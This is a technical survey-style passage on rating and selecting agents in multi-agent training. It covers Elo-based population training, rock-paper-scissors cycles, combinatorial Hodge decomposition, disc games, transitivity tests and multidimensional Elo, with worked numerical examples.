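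Two professional games testers then looked for weaknesses by playing as a team, talking freely, against a fixed pair of agents on one complicated map that had not appeared in training. After six hours they could win consistently, having studied and mapped the agents' preferred routes and coordinated their captures to avoid those routes. When the map changed every game, as in training, they found no reliable strategy even after twelve hours of practice, winning 25% of games and drawing 6.3%. The agents' high ratings were accurate for the conditions in which they were measured, but did not show that two people could learn to beat the agents on a fixed map.

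The population's own contribution is harder to measure. A cooperative version of the game with no opponents allows a comparison, because the number of flags is a fixed score. Agents with a standard reward scheme scored 9 flags per match after training by self-play and 14 after training in a population with PBT. The complete system, which also had learned rewards and a better network design, scored 37. The increase from 9 to 14 does not isolate the value of selecting agents by Elo, because agents in the population also had more varied partners and opponents.

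### Simulated soccer

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, applied the same approach to two-against-two soccer in a physics simulator. They used Elo as the fitness, the score that decides which agents survive, because it measures their actual goal, winning against other agents, whereas hand-made rewards can distort that goal. For example, an agent rewarded for running towards the ball may do nothing but chase it.

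The details differ from Capture the Flag in ways that matter for selection:

| | Capture the Flag | Simulated soccer |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 30 | 32 |
| Choice of players | similar ratings favoured | uniformly random |
| Team rating | sum of members' ratings | average of members' ratings |
| Copying threshold | stronger team wins 70% | weaker agent wins less than 47% |
| Rating gap needed to copy | about 74 points | about 21 points |
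| Settings inherited | all | each with probability 50% |
| Chance of perturbing a setting | 5% | 10% |

The soccer training combined its low threshold with ratings that changed very slowly. The update constant K was 0.1, instead of the usual 16 or 32, because single results in this game are mostly luck. A win in an even match adds 0.05 points to the winner's rating, so a 21-point gap takes hundreds of games to open. To preserve diversity, new copies also had to train for a set period before other agents could copy them.

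Selection improved the agents quickly once it began. The reward for moving towards the ball lost importance over time, and long passes became more common until they were as frequent as long interceptions. The penalty for conceding a goal shrank towards zero and later grew again, as agents learned to attack before they learned to defend.

Liu and colleagues had no human players or scripted programs to compare with, so they built their own test. They took ten teams from earlier training runs with various methods, played a million matches among them, and applied Nash averaging, which weights agents by their share of an equilibrium mixture. Only three teams, A, B and C, received any weight. A won or drew 59.7% of its games against B, B 71.1% against C, and C 65.3% against A.

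These figures include draws, so they do not prove a cycle alone. A is the favourite against B only if fewer than about 19% of their games were drawn. The equilibrium provides the missing evidence, because every team with a share in it must break even against the mixture. To do that, each team must either beat one of the other two and lose to the other, or tie with both. If each team beats one and loses to one, the three form a cycle.

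Elo, by contrast, ranked B first with 1084 points, C second with 1069 and A fifth with 1016. These ratings imply that B should beat A about 60% of the time (Liu and colleagues put it at 62%), but A actually had the better record. Liu and colleagues therefore judged new agents by their goal difference against all three teams, weighted by the equilibrium. The team that came first by Elo in a final tournament was not the best against the three test teams.

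### Language models that write the policies

*PolicyEvolve* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses ratings in the same way but trains no networks. Instead, a language model writes each policy as a Python program. The programs play a wrestling game in which two balls try to push each other out of a ring. In one call, the language model then reads the match records, lists the program's weaknesses and suggests changes. In another, it rewrites the code.

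A program joins the permanent pool once it wins more than 60% of its games against opponents from that pool. Programs in the pool play each other for Elo ratings, starting from an initial score such as 1200, and the three highest-rated serve as examples for the next program. The language model's rewriting replaces both gradient descent and random perturbation, but the selection step is recognisably that of PBT.

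Ratings also influence the choice of opponents. The probability of choosing a program is proportional to e^R, where R is its rating. If R is in ordinary Elo points, as in the published formula, opponents would vary little, because a program rated ten points above another is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen. The formula would need a scaling factor to spread matches over the pool.

After 20 rounds, newer programs generally had higher ratings, and the final one won every game against four simpler alternatives. Lv and colleagues take the rising ratings as evidence of steady improvement, but some rise was likely anyway because a program could enter the pool only by beating its existing members on average. In the final comparison, each of the five programs beat every program ranked below it, so the results don't show how Elo selection works when programs beat one another in a cycle. The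 study also tested only the wrestling game.

### Selection in a cyclic game

Rock-paper-scissors shows what can go wrong. In this example, 30 agents each play a fixed move, with a win scored as 1 and a tie as 0.5. The first population below has slightly too many rock agents. Six rock agents and three scissors agents then copy paper agents, which gives the second population.

| | Agents before | Average score before | Agents after | Average score after |
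|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 12 | 0.50 | 6 | 0.30 |
| Paper | 9 | 0.55 | 18 | 0.50 |
| Scissors | 9 | 0.45 | 6 | 0.70 |

Paper leads at first because it beats the most common move. The system copies it, paper becomes the most common move, and scissors goes from last place to first. No agent has become better or worse at anything. In this game an agent's average score is

0.5 + (number of agents it beats − number of agents that beat it) / 60,

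which depends only on the composition of the population. Selection changes that composition and then responds to the change, so it ends up chasing its own earlier decisions.

Elo ratings have the same problem because, in a balanced round robin, they rank agents by average score. In the first population, paper is rated about 35 points above rock and 70 above scissors, although it loses every game against scissors. These gaps are large enough to trigger copying under the soccer rule, but even the larger one is just below the 74 points required in Capture the Flag. In the second population, scissors is rated about 158 points above paper, which is enough under either rule. A high threshold can therefore delay the chase but not prevent it, particularly as noise can push a rating gap over the threshold.

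Copying can also end the cycle in a worse way, by eliminating a move. If the first population follows the original PBT rule, the bottom six agents copy from the top six in each round. The number of scissors players falls in the first round, and the number of rock players falls in the second. By the third round, no rock players are left. Nothing can then beat scissors, so it spreads until all 30 agents play it after about seven rounds. They all have an average score of 0.5 and the same rating, but a single rock player would beat them all. Perturbing the settings cannot bring rock back directly, so an agent would have to learn it again.

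### Evidence from trained populations

The example proves that selection by average score can go in circles, but its agents cannot learn, and each has only one move. Real agents can learn to handle several kinds of opponent at once. The studies above give only partial evidence on whether they do so fast enough to overcome the selection effect.

The soccer study found that trained teams formed a cycle and that Elo ranked them misleadingly. But the ten teams came from different training methods, and the cycle appeared in a tournament after their training. Liu and colleagues did not report that Elo made a population rotate through strategies by repeatedly selecting the latest winner.

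There is even less evidence that Capture the Flag is intransitive. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *AI in Human-computer Gaming*, list it as intransitive, but they list all eight games in their comparison that way, reasoning that most games mix ordered and cyclic relations. The agents improved against humans and scripted programs that stayed the same, so they were not just cycling through strategies.

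Some of the agents' habits came and went. Following a teammate became very common midway through training and then almost disappeared, while defending the home base became more frequent again towards the end. Agents might produce such swings by adapting to whichever opponents were in the population at the time, or by dropping a beginner's tactic once they learned a better one. The same two explanations could account for the changing penalty for conceding goals in soccer. To tell them apart, one would have to keep the replaced agents and play them against their replacements. If the replaced agents often won, selection would be favoring agents suited to the current population rather than more skilled ones.

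### Varied opponents and close matches

Defenders of these systems can reply that a varied population reduces the problem. An agent that regularly faces rock, paper and scissors players cannot do well for long by exploiting only one of them, at least in a game where it can recognise its opponent's strategy and adapt.

McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, provide some support. They trained populations of different sizes and measured diversity as the chance that two random agents would act differently in the same situation. Larger populations were more diverse in all four games they studied. In a simplified, two-dimensional Capture the Flag, they were also stronger:

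| Population size | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 751 |
| 2 | 936 |
| 4 | 1042 |
| 8 | 1123 |
| 16 | 1145 |

Larger populations also helped in a cooperative cooking game, but made no significant difference in a harvesting game or a traffic game. The experiment varied the number of agents rather than the copying rule, so it is stronger evidence for training with many partners and opponents than for selecting them by Elo. Copying works against diversity because each replacement removes one agent and duplicates another. Jaderberg and colleagues (2018) list the difficulty of maintaining diversity and the greediness of PBT as limitations of their system.

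Matching agents of similar skill stops an agent from building up a high rating by beating many copies of a much weaker one, because the two seldom meet. This helps when ability varies widely across the population.

Within a rock-paper-scissors cycle of equals, however, Elo predicts that every match will be even, so the matchmaker cannot use ratings to choose between opponents. This error helps training. If the Capture the Flag formula used the true win probabilities, a rock player in the first population above would meet other rocks about 98% of the time and would hardly ever face the paper players that beat it. With Elo's predictions, all three kinds keep playing each other, so an agent that keeps losing to paper gets the experience it needs to learn how to respond.

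## Splitting game results into an additive and a cyclic part

The combinatorial Hodge decomposition splits a complete table of log-odds into an additive part, which ratings describe exactly, and a cyclic part, which they don't capture at all. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) applied it to ranking films and other items from incomplete scores. Balduzzi and colleagues (2018) then used it on populations of agents.

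The calculation has three steps:

1. Average each row of the log-odds matrix L, counting the zero on the diagonal. The averages are the ratings r(i).
2. Take the differences of the ratings, A(i, j) = r(i) − r(j). This is the additive part.
3. Subtract it from the original matrix. The remainder, C = L − A, is the cyclic part.

Suppose agent 1 beats agent 2 with log-odds of 1.25 (78% of the time), agent 2 beats agent 3 by the same margin, and agent 3 beats agent 1 with log-odds of 0.5 (62%).

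| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0 | 1.25 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Agent 2 | −1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 0.5 | −1.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

The ratings are 0.25, 0 and −0.25, and each match splits as follows.

| Match | Log-odds | Additive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 against 3 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 against 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
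| Sum of squares | 3.375 | 0.375 | 3 |

The additive part accounts for 0.375 / 3.375, or 11%, of the squared size of the matrix. The other 89% is the cyclic part, a game of rock-paper-scissors in which every advantage is equally large. Each agent's advantages and disadvantages in this part cancel out, so it does not affect any agent's average result over opponents.

These ratings differ slightly from Elo ratings. Fitting Elo to the same three agents in a balanced round robin gives 0.21, 0 and −0.21, which puts agent 1 about 36 points above agent 2 instead of 43. As in the earlier example with copies of an agent, the two differ because the population is not additive. An unbalanced schedule adds another error, which Hamilton and colleagues describe as a bias in estimating the additive part.

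### Gradient, divergence and curl

The theory's terms come from the study of flows such as wind and water. Each log-odds entry represents a flow between two agents.

The additive part of the game results is a gradient, which is a flow that assigns each pair of agents the difference between their ratings. These differences sum to zero around any loop of agents, because the loop ends at the same rating where it started.

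Divergence is the net flow out of a town. Balduzzi and colleagues divide it by the number of agents, which makes it the row average.

Curl is the total flow around a triangle, L(i, j) + L(j, k) + L(k, i). It is zero for every triangle in an additive population and 3 in the example. The cyclic part consists entirely of curl. To see this, fix agents i and j and average the curl over all n choices of the third agent k:

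(1/n) · sum over k of [L(i, j) + L(j, k) + L(k, i)] = L(i, j) + r(j) − r(i) = C(i, j).

In the example, the triangle of agents 1, 2 and 3 has a curl of 3. The curl is 0 when k is 1 or 2, so the average over the three values of k is 1, as in the table.

The two parts are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying their matching entries and adding up the products gives zero. For the three matches, the sum is 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0. The sum is zero for any population because it multiplies each rating by the total of a row or column of C, and all those totals are zero. The squared sizes therefore add up, as with the sides of a right-angled triangle, so each part can be given as a percentage. It also follows that the row averages are the least-squares ratings, so any other ratings would leave a larger remainder.

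The additive part of a population of n agents has n − 1 independent numbers, and the cyclic part has (n − 1)(n − 2)/2. For 100 agents, that is 99 and 4,851. How cyclic a game is depends on how much an agent's results vary with its opponent. Strang and colleagues prove that competition becomes more cyclic as the correlation ρ between A's performance against B and against C falls. If the agents are independent draws from one source and all of them play each other, the expected squared size of the cyclic part, as a fraction of the expected total, is (1 − 2ρ)(n − 2)/n. In an additive game, ρ is 0.5 and this fraction is zero. If A's performance against B doesn't help predict its performance against C, ρ is zero and the fraction is (n − 2)/n, or 98% for 100 agents.

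### A cyclic part without a cycle

The name "cyclic part" is misleading, and "non-additive part" would be more accurate, because a population can have a large cyclic part without containing any cycles. Tripling the ratings in the example to 0.75, 0 and −0.75, while keeping the cyclic part the same, gives agent 1 log-odds of 1.75 against agent 2, agent 2 log-odds of 1.75 against agent 3, and agent 1 log-odds of 0.5 against agent 3. The agents now rank 1, 2, 3 with no cycle, but the curl is still 3 and the cyclic part still makes up 47% of the squared size.

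Jiang and colleagues make the same point about tables that record only who wins. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, a cycle of three has a curl of 3 or −3, but an ordered triple still has a curl of 1 or −1 rather than zero. These nonzero curls add up in large populations. If 100 agents have a strict ranking and the higher-ranked agent has the same probability of winning each match, say 75%, the cyclic part holds 33% of the squared size, although there are no cycles. The cyclic part also holds about a third of the squared size in the ordered three-player game that Elo misranks.

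A third of a triple's curl is the advantage that the cyclic part gives each agent in the loop over the next. The triple forms a cycle if and only if this advantage is greater than every rating lead that runs against it. In the original example, the advantage is 1 and the opposing lead, agent 1's over agent 3, is 0.5. With the tripled ratings, the lead is 1.5, so the cycle disappears. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) also treats cyclicality and intransitivity as separate properties. Singh and Davidov's later test for lack of fit detects a non-zero cyclic part, which they say makes intransitivity likely but not certain.

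For three agents, the percentages sometimes show whether there is a cycle. There is none if the cyclic part makes up no more than a third of the squared size, and there must be one if it makes up more than two thirds. Between those limits, there may or may not be a cycle. Larger populations have no such lower limit, since three nearly equal agents can form a cycle that adds almost nothing to the total squared size.

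To find cycles, one has to look at who beats whom. If there are no ties, let s(i) be the number of agents that i beats minus the number that beat i. Jiang and colleagues cite a formula by the statisticians Kendall and Smith:

number of cyclic triples = n(n² − 1)/24 − (1/8) · sum over i of s(i)².

In the worked example, every s(i) is zero, so the count is 3 · 8/24 = 1. With the tripled ratings, the s(i) values are 2, 0 and −2, so the count is zero.

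Unlike this count, the size of the cyclic part depends on how one measures the margin of a win. For example, suppose the log-odds for three agents are exactly additive, each agent beats the one ranked just below it 88% of the time, and the top agent beats the bottom one 98% of the time. The cyclic part is then zero on the log-odds scale, but it makes up about 5% of the total squared size if one uses the win rate minus the loss rate. Percentages from studies that use different scales are therefore not directly comparable.

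### Disc games and strategic dimensions

The additive part needs one number per agent, but the cyclic part needs at least two. The Schur decomposition, which works for any antisymmetric matrix, supplies them in pairs. It breaks the matrix into two-dimensional blocks, and each block gives every agent a point (x, y) in a plane. The block's contribution to the match between i and j is

x(i) · y(j) − y(i) · x(j).

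The disc game (Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) has only one such block, and its agents are points in a disc. Agent i's payoff against agent j is the product of their distances from the centre and the sine of the angle from i to j. An agent therefore beats everyone in the half-turn anticlockwise from it and loses to everyone in the other half. Moving an agent straight outwards makes its wins and losses more decisive without changing who wins. The cyclic part of the worked example corresponds to three points 120 degrees apart, each about 1.07 from the centre.

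If agents are spread evenly over the disc, the game is purely cyclic, because every agent's wins and losses average to zero. The best response to any opponent is the point on the rim a quarter-turn clockwise from that opponent. Self-play therefore keeps circling the disc.

A particular set of agents in a disc may still have a clear order. Bertrand and colleagues show that a cycle runs through all the agents if the centre lies inside the shape they enclose, and that they are fully transitive if it lies outside. Elo is a special case in which every agent lies on the line x = 1, at a height of minus its rating. The formula then reduces to r(i) − r(j), and there can be no cycles because the line does not pass through the centre.

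Bertrand and colleagues apply the decomposition to the whole log-odds matrix, without subtracting ratings first, and prove that at most one of the resulting discs is transitive. In a transitive disc, one can rotate the axes so that every agent has a positive coordinate along one axis. The agents' coordinates in different discs are orthogonal, but two lists of positive numbers cannot be orthogonal because their dot product is positive.

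*Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) states that any symmetric zero-sum game with finitely many strategies is a sum of disc games. *Principal Trade-off Analysis* (2022) interprets each disc game as a strategic trade-off and keeps only the largest few, much as principal component analysis keeps only the main directions of variation in a dataset.

The rank of the matrix is twice the number of non-zero blocks, so it measures how many strategic dimensions the population has. A matrix of rank 2 fits in one plane, while one of rank 4 needs at least two separate planes, one of which may be the additive part. Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with four artificial populations of 40 agents, all of which can be drawn in one or two dimensions. Sampling noise gives nearly every measured matrix the highest rank possible, so in practice it is more useful to count the blocks that are clearly larger than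 the noise.

A long cycle can occur in a game with few dimensions. Agents spaced evenly around a disc form a cycle of length n, but their matrix has rank 2 however many there are. Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) say that the length of the longest cycle sets a lower limit on the dimension. They calculate a rank of n − 1 for a cycle of n agents if n is odd and n − 2 if it is even, but they assume that each agent beats only the next one and ties with the rest.

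### Telling real cycles from noise

Sampling noise ends up mostly in the cyclic part because that part has many more dimensions. If every entry has independent noise of the same size, the additive part gets 2/n of the total squared noise for n agents, or 2% for 100 agents.

Suppose the 100 agents are truly additive and closely matched, with a rating standard deviation of 17 Elo points, and each pair plays 200 matches. The noise in each log-odds entry then has a standard deviation of about 0.14, which is enough to make the measured matrix look roughly half cyclic.

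Noise also creates apparent cycles. If three agents are exactly equal, each match has a random winner, and two of the eight possible combinations of winners are cycles. A population of 100 equal agents contains 161,700 triples, so about 40,000 of them would look like cycles.

An apparent cycle among three agents is good evidence of a real one only if each agent's win rate against the next is clearly above 50%. If the three agents were chosen in advance, a separate one-sided test of each result at the 5% level is enough. In the worked example, the closest match is 62% to 38%, which would pass after about 45 games if the observed win rate equalled the true one. If someone searches 100 agents for cycles, the threshold has to allow for 4,950 pairs, and the same match would need more than 300 games.

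Such tests take transitivity as the null hypothesis, so failing to reject it does not show that the population is transitive. There may have been too few matches to detect a violation. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) takes a violation of this condition as the null hypothesis, so rejecting it is evidence that the condition holds.

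Let m be the number of matches per pair. For an observed win rate x, define

E(x) = 2m · [x · log(2x) + (1 − x) · log(2 − 2x)].

E is zero for an even result and grows as the result becomes more lopsided or the number of matches rises. A triple can form a cycle in two directions. For each direction, the test sums E over the results that contradict it. The test statistic is the smallest of these sums over both directions and all triples. If it exceeds 4.23, we can conclude at the 5% level that the population is transitive. The thresholds for the 10% and 1% levels are 2.95 and 7.29.

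In the worked example, no result contradicts the cycle, so if the observed winners match the true ones, the statistic is zero no matter how many matches the agents play. With the tripled ratings, only agent 1's 62% win rate against agent 3 contradicts the cycle, and about 70 matches per pair would be enough to reach the threshold.

The same thresholds apply to any number of agents, because Toyoda proves that the worst-case error rate is the same as for three. In simulations with 3, 10 and 15 items, the rate of false conclusions stayed close to 5% even in the worst case. But a single unresolved triple prevents a conclusion about the whole population, so the test will rarely succeed with many near-identical saved versions of an agent. A low statistic is not evidence of a cycle. The test also requires every pair to have played the same number of games.

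Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, estimate the probability of intransitivity directly. Their model gives each match an additive and a cyclic term, and its prior assumptions pull the cyclic terms towards zero unless the data strongly support them. The fitting procedure draws thousands of plausible log-odds matrices, and the estimated probability is the proportion that violate transitivity. Each draw is checked for who beats whom, because a non-zero cyclic part does not always produce a cycle.

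In a simulation of ten competitors with substantial cyclic parts and 20 matches per pair, the plain version of the model produced 95% intervals for the log-odds that contained the true value 93% of the time. Intervals from an ordinary Bradley-Terry model contained it 36% of the time.

Two animal datasets illustrate strong and weak evidence about transitivity. In 10,693 fights among ten canaries, every sample drawn from the model was intransitive, and the cyclic part accounted for an estimated 43% of the squared size. In one well-supported cycle, a female dominated her mate, he dominated another male, and that male dominated her. This analysis used an extended model that also accounted for sex and mating. The data on nine guanacos, relatives of the llama, covered only 503 interactions, about 14 per pair compared with 238 for the canaries. The estimated probability of transitivity was 63%,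 too uncertain to settle whether the guanacos' dominance relations were transitive.

For large populations, the probability that a particular cycle exists is more useful than the probability that any cycle exists, because a tiny cyclic term can reverse a nearly even match. Computation is also a limit, since the number of cyclic terms grows with the square of the population, from 36 for ten agents to 4,851 for a hundred.

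### Missing matches and missing agents

If some pairs of agents have never played, least squares can still find ratings as long as a chain of matches links all the agents, but the ratings are no longer simple row averages. Checking triangles may also miss a cycle. Jiang and colleagues give an example in which six agents form a loop, each preferred to the next, while every triangle with complete data is perfectly consistent. They call this kind of remainder harmonic. It cannot occur when every pair has played, because every loop can then be divided into triangles.

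The data also can't determine the result of an unplayed match. Okahara and colleagues' model estimates such results, but they describe the estimates as extrapolation.

Missing agents are a harder problem, as when a population has rock and paper players but no scissors player. Without agent 3, the cyclic part of the worked example is zero, as it always is with only two agents. If a training system then discarded agent 2 as inferior, it would lose the only one of the three that beats agent 3. Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) warn that any agent that appears dominated may be part of a cycle that is only partly observed.

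Playing more matches between agents 1 and 2 would make their win rate more precise but would never reveal the cycle. Similarly, the rank reflects only the agents tested. Apart from noise, adding agents can raise it but never lower it, so the measured number of strategic dimensions is a minimum for the whole game. For example, researchers found KataGo's weakness only when they trained a new opponent to find it. Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) suggest training against random mixtures of opponents, which would eventually uncover all the missing dimensions, but they give no limit on how long this would take.

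## Rating systems that give each agent several numbers

If one number per agent cannot describe a cycle, the natural next step is to use more. Balduzzi and colleagues (2018) proposed multidimensional Elo, or mElo, which keeps the ordinary rating r(i) and gives each agent two further numbers, x(i) and y(i). The predicted log-odds of i beating j are

r(i) − r(j) + x(i) · y(j) − y(i) · x(j),

and the logistic function converts them into a win probability, as in Elo. The rating difference covers the additive part of the game. The new term is a disc game with x(i) and y(i) as the agent's coordinates, and it approximates the cyclic part. Games with more strategic dimensions may need more discs, each of which adds two numbers per agent.

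### Why a list of skills is not enough

A simpler design would score each agent on several skills, such as attack and defence, and add up the scores with fixed weights. If attack has a weight of 0.7 and defence 0.3, an agent with scores of 10 and 20 has a total of 13. The prediction for a match depends only on the difference between the two agents' totals, so the total is an Elo rating and cannot represent a cycle, however many skills go into it.

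In mElo, the weights come from the opponent. When i plays j, x(i) has weight y(j) and y(i) has weight −x(j), so the same trait can help against one opponent and hurt against another. *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (2024) describes an alternative, the BC model, which learns vectors that represent a player's offence and defence.

The size of the cyclic term is the area of a parallelogram whose sides run from the centre of the disc to the two agents, and its sign depends on which agent lies clockwise of the other. The term is zero when both agents lie in the same direction from the centre. Rotating the whole disc changes no prediction, so an agent's x and y have no meaning on their own.

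### The test on Go programs

Ratings plus one disc can fit the win rates of any three agents exactly, so a three-agent example cannot test mElo. Balduzzi and colleagues tested it on the same eight Go programs they had used to test Elo, which were Zen and seven versions of AlphaGo. They measured the error as the square root of the summed squared differences between predicted and actual win rates. It was 0.85 for Elo and 0.35 for mElo with one disc, or typically about 11 percentage points per pairing for Elo and 5 for mElo.

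For the three programs that form a cycle, mElo names the right favourite every time:

| Match | Actual win rate | Elo | mElo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, value against AlphaGo, policy | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo, policy against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against AlphaGo, value | 60% | 42% | 55% |

mElo was certain to improve on Elo somewhat, because it uses 24 numbers to describe 28 win rates, while Elo uses eight. The test shows that one disc captures most of what Elo misses in this population, but it is weak evidence of how well mElo would predict matches it was not fitted to.

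### Feedback loops in the update

Like Elo, mElo can learn from one match at a time. If S is the result for agent i and q is the predicted win probability, the new numbers change by

x(i) ← x(i) + η · (S − q) · y(j)

y(i) ← y(i) − η · (S − q) · x(j),

where η sets the step size. A win moves i towards the direction a quarter-turn clockwise from j, which is where the best response to j lies. Agent j moves too, by the corresponding rule.

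An Elo update cannot exceed K points, but these steps grow with the opponent's distance from the centre. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2026), in *A Practical Guide to the Multi-Dimensional Elo Rating System*, show that this can create feedback loops. In their example, two agents have no separate ratings and are both at distance d from the centre, at right angles to each other. The predicted log-odds are then d², and each match multiplies d by 1 + η(S − q).

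Suppose η is 0.9 and both agents are near the centre, so q is about 0.5. A win for the first agent multiplies d by 1.45 and a loss multiplies it by 0.55, so one win and one loss together leave d at 80% of its previous value. Even if the first agent wins six games in every ten, d shrinks by 15% every ten games. The prediction drifts towards 50% and stays there, although the true figure is 60%. In other cases the vectors grow without limit.

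The fix is to divide each step by the square root of |c(i)|² + |c(j)|², where |c(i)| is agent i's distance from the centre. No step can then be longer than η, and near the centre a win and a loss move the agents by equal amounts in opposite directions. Hamilton and colleagues tested this on three simulated agents in a cycle, each of which beat the next 80% of the time. The predicted win rates approached the true ones over about 1,000 games and then fluctuated around them.

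The flaw matters less with small steps. By the same calculation, an η of 0.1 causes shrinking only when the true win rate is below about 51%, and then a prediction of 50% is nearly right. But the sample code that Balduzzi and colleagues published uses a step size of 1 for x and y. It also accepts a win rate averaged over many matches instead of a single result, which would prevent the shrinking in this example.

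Three further differences from Elo affect anyone who uses mElo:

- Agents need random starting positions. If they all start at the centre, none of them ever moves, because every step is a multiple of the opponent's coordinates. If they all start at the same point elsewhere, a system with several discs can never use more than one disc's worth of detail.
- Two runs on the same data can end with different coordinates and the same predictions. Hamilton and colleagues therefore advise comparing the predicted win rates and ignoring the coordinates.
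- A chain of shared opponents no longer settles every match. Suppose A has played B and C, and D has also played B and C. Elo can predict A against D, but a single disc leaves that result undetermined.

### Strength and consistency

Bertrand and colleagues drop the separate rating and describe the whole log-odds matrix with discs. Hamilton and colleagues do the same in their version of mElo, because the original update lets the coordinates absorb some of the additive part.

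With one disc, each agent has two numbers, u(i) and v(i), and the predicted log-odds are u(i) · v(j) − v(i) · u(j). If every v is positive, this equals

v(i) · v(j) · (s(i) − s(j)), where s(i) = u(i) / v(i).

Bertrand and colleagues call s the agent's strength and v its consistency. The stronger agent is always the favourite, and the two agents' consistencies determine by how much. A highly consistent agent beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones by wide margins. Elo is the special case in which every agent has a consistency of 1.

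Adding a second number for consistency corrects the ranking in the three-player example that Elo misranks, where the win rates are 55%, 55% and 95%. Strengths of 2, 1 and 0 with consistencies of 0.08, 2.43 and 1.21 reproduce all three win rates. Player 1 is the strongest but so inconsistent that all its matches are close.

After each match, strength changes by η · (S − q) · v(i) · v(j), and consistency changes by η · (S − q) · v(j) · (s(i) − s(j)). Both agents' consistency rises when the stronger one wins and falls when the weaker one wins.

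These meanings apply only to a transitive disc, in which the centre lies outside the shape that the agents enclose. All the agents then fit within a half-turn around the centre, so they can be ranked by direction. If the agents surround the centre, each agent beats the next one anticlockwise. A disc is either fully transitive or fully cyclic, unless the centre lies on the edge of the shape.

A single disc therefore cannot correctly predict the favourite in every pairing when one champion beats everyone and the other agents form a cycle. Adding a second disc solves this. So does mElo's separate rating, because the champion can be placed at the centre of the disc and given a high rating. At most one disc in a decomposition is transitive, so at most one can supply strengths and consistencies.

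### Predicting hidden results

Bertrand and colleagues compared Elo with these systems in the test where they hid a fifth of the results in artificial games. The games mixed the log-odds of an Elo game and a purely cyclic disc game in different proportions. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, calculated from their mean squared errors.

| Weight of the Elo game | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
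|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo (1 number per agent) | 0 | 10 | 19 | 25 | 28 |
| One disc (2 numbers) | 0 | 10 | 18 | 11 | 0.2 |
| mElo (3 numbers) | 5 | 10 | 19 | 12 | 7 |
| Two discs (4 numbers) | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.1 |

One disc models either pure game almost perfectly, but it is hardly better than Elo when the two games are mixed with equal weights. Such a mixture has two components of similar size, and one disc can represent only one of them. Two discs can in principle represent every mixture exactly, so their remaining errors come from the fitting procedure.

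mElo's error of 5 points in the pure Elo game is odd, since mElo includes Elo as a special case. Vadori and Savani, who used the same implementation, say it averages the win rate minus the loss rate rather than the log-odds. An Elo game is not exactly additive on that scale, which probably explains the error. The comparison is therefore somewhat unfair to mElo as Balduzzi and colleagues defined it.

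Bertrand and colleagues repeated the test on payoff matrices from many games played by programs. On average, discs predicted hidden results better than Elo and mElo, and needed fewer numbers per agent than mElo. The gains over Elo were largest in games with strong cycles, such as Blotto, in which players divide troops among battlefields, and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards.

Giving each agent more numbers did not always improve predictions. In two artificial games with random payoffs, the larger models fitted the noise and predicted worse. The extra numbers also did not help in Connect Four or in a small version of the board game Quoridor, and Bertrand and colleagues have no explanation for this.

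Records of human games are much sparser than these matrices. In the data that Tang and colleagues collected, tennis players averaged about 50 matches each, and a vector system did worse than Elo, with a loss of 0.637 against 0.624. Hearthstone had 27 types of deck with about 4,600 games each, and the vector system did better there, with a loss of 0.685 against Elo's 0.690. In simulations where skills changed and matchmaking was not random, Elo still did reasonably well but the vector system became much worse.

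Hamilton and colleagues suspect that incorrect use of mElo largely explains such disappointing results. For now, scarce data is the better-supported explanation, because vector systems without the repair already beat Elo when games are plentiful. Feedback loops could still contribute, and ruling that out would require running the repaired version on the same data.

### Ratings that aim only at the order

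Elo, mElo and the disc decomposition are all fitted to win probabilities, and a fit can reduce total error while predicting the wrong favourite in a close match. Vadori and Savani give an example with four agents in a clear order. Agent 2 beats agent 3 53% of the time, but Elo, mElo's separate rating and the strengths from the disc decomposition all rate agent 3 higher. They also construct an ordered population of five agents whose decomposition consists of two cyclic discs, so neither disc gives a ranking.

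Their alternative prioritises ranking the agents in the right order. They prove that in a transitive population without ties, each agent i can be given a number Φ(i) such that i is the favourite against j exactly when Φ(i) is greater than Φ(j). They call Φ an ordinal potential, a term from game theory. The size of the difference between Φ(i) and Φ(j) does not indicate the win rate.

In a population with cycles, the relaxed rule requires an agent to be rated at least as high as every agent it usually beats. All agents in a cycle then have equal ratings. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, then Φ(A) ≥ Φ(B) ≥ Φ(C) ≥ Φ(A), so the three ratings are equal. Among 20 of the AlphaStar agents, seven had ratings of their own, twelve shared one rating because they belonged to a single large cycle, and one lost to all the others.

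Two agents with equal ratings are not necessarily evenly matched. A neural network also learns a set of cyclic discs, which determine the favourites within a cycle, and separate increasing curves, which convert the scores into win rates. The curves cannot change which agent is the favourite, so the network can improve its probabilities without changing the order. The next table shows how often each system predicted the right favourite, excluding ties. Every system except Elo had three discs.

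| Game | Elo | mElo | Disc decomposition | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blotto (5 troops, 3 battlefields) | 71% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Kuhn poker | 81% | 91% | 92% | 96% |
| AlphaStar | 86% | 92% | 92% | 95% |
| Connect Four | 86% | 94% | 94% | 97% |

The potential-based method is slower to compute. Its advantage here is also mostly in describing known results rather than predicting new ones, because the systems had trained on 90% of the pairs these figures cover.

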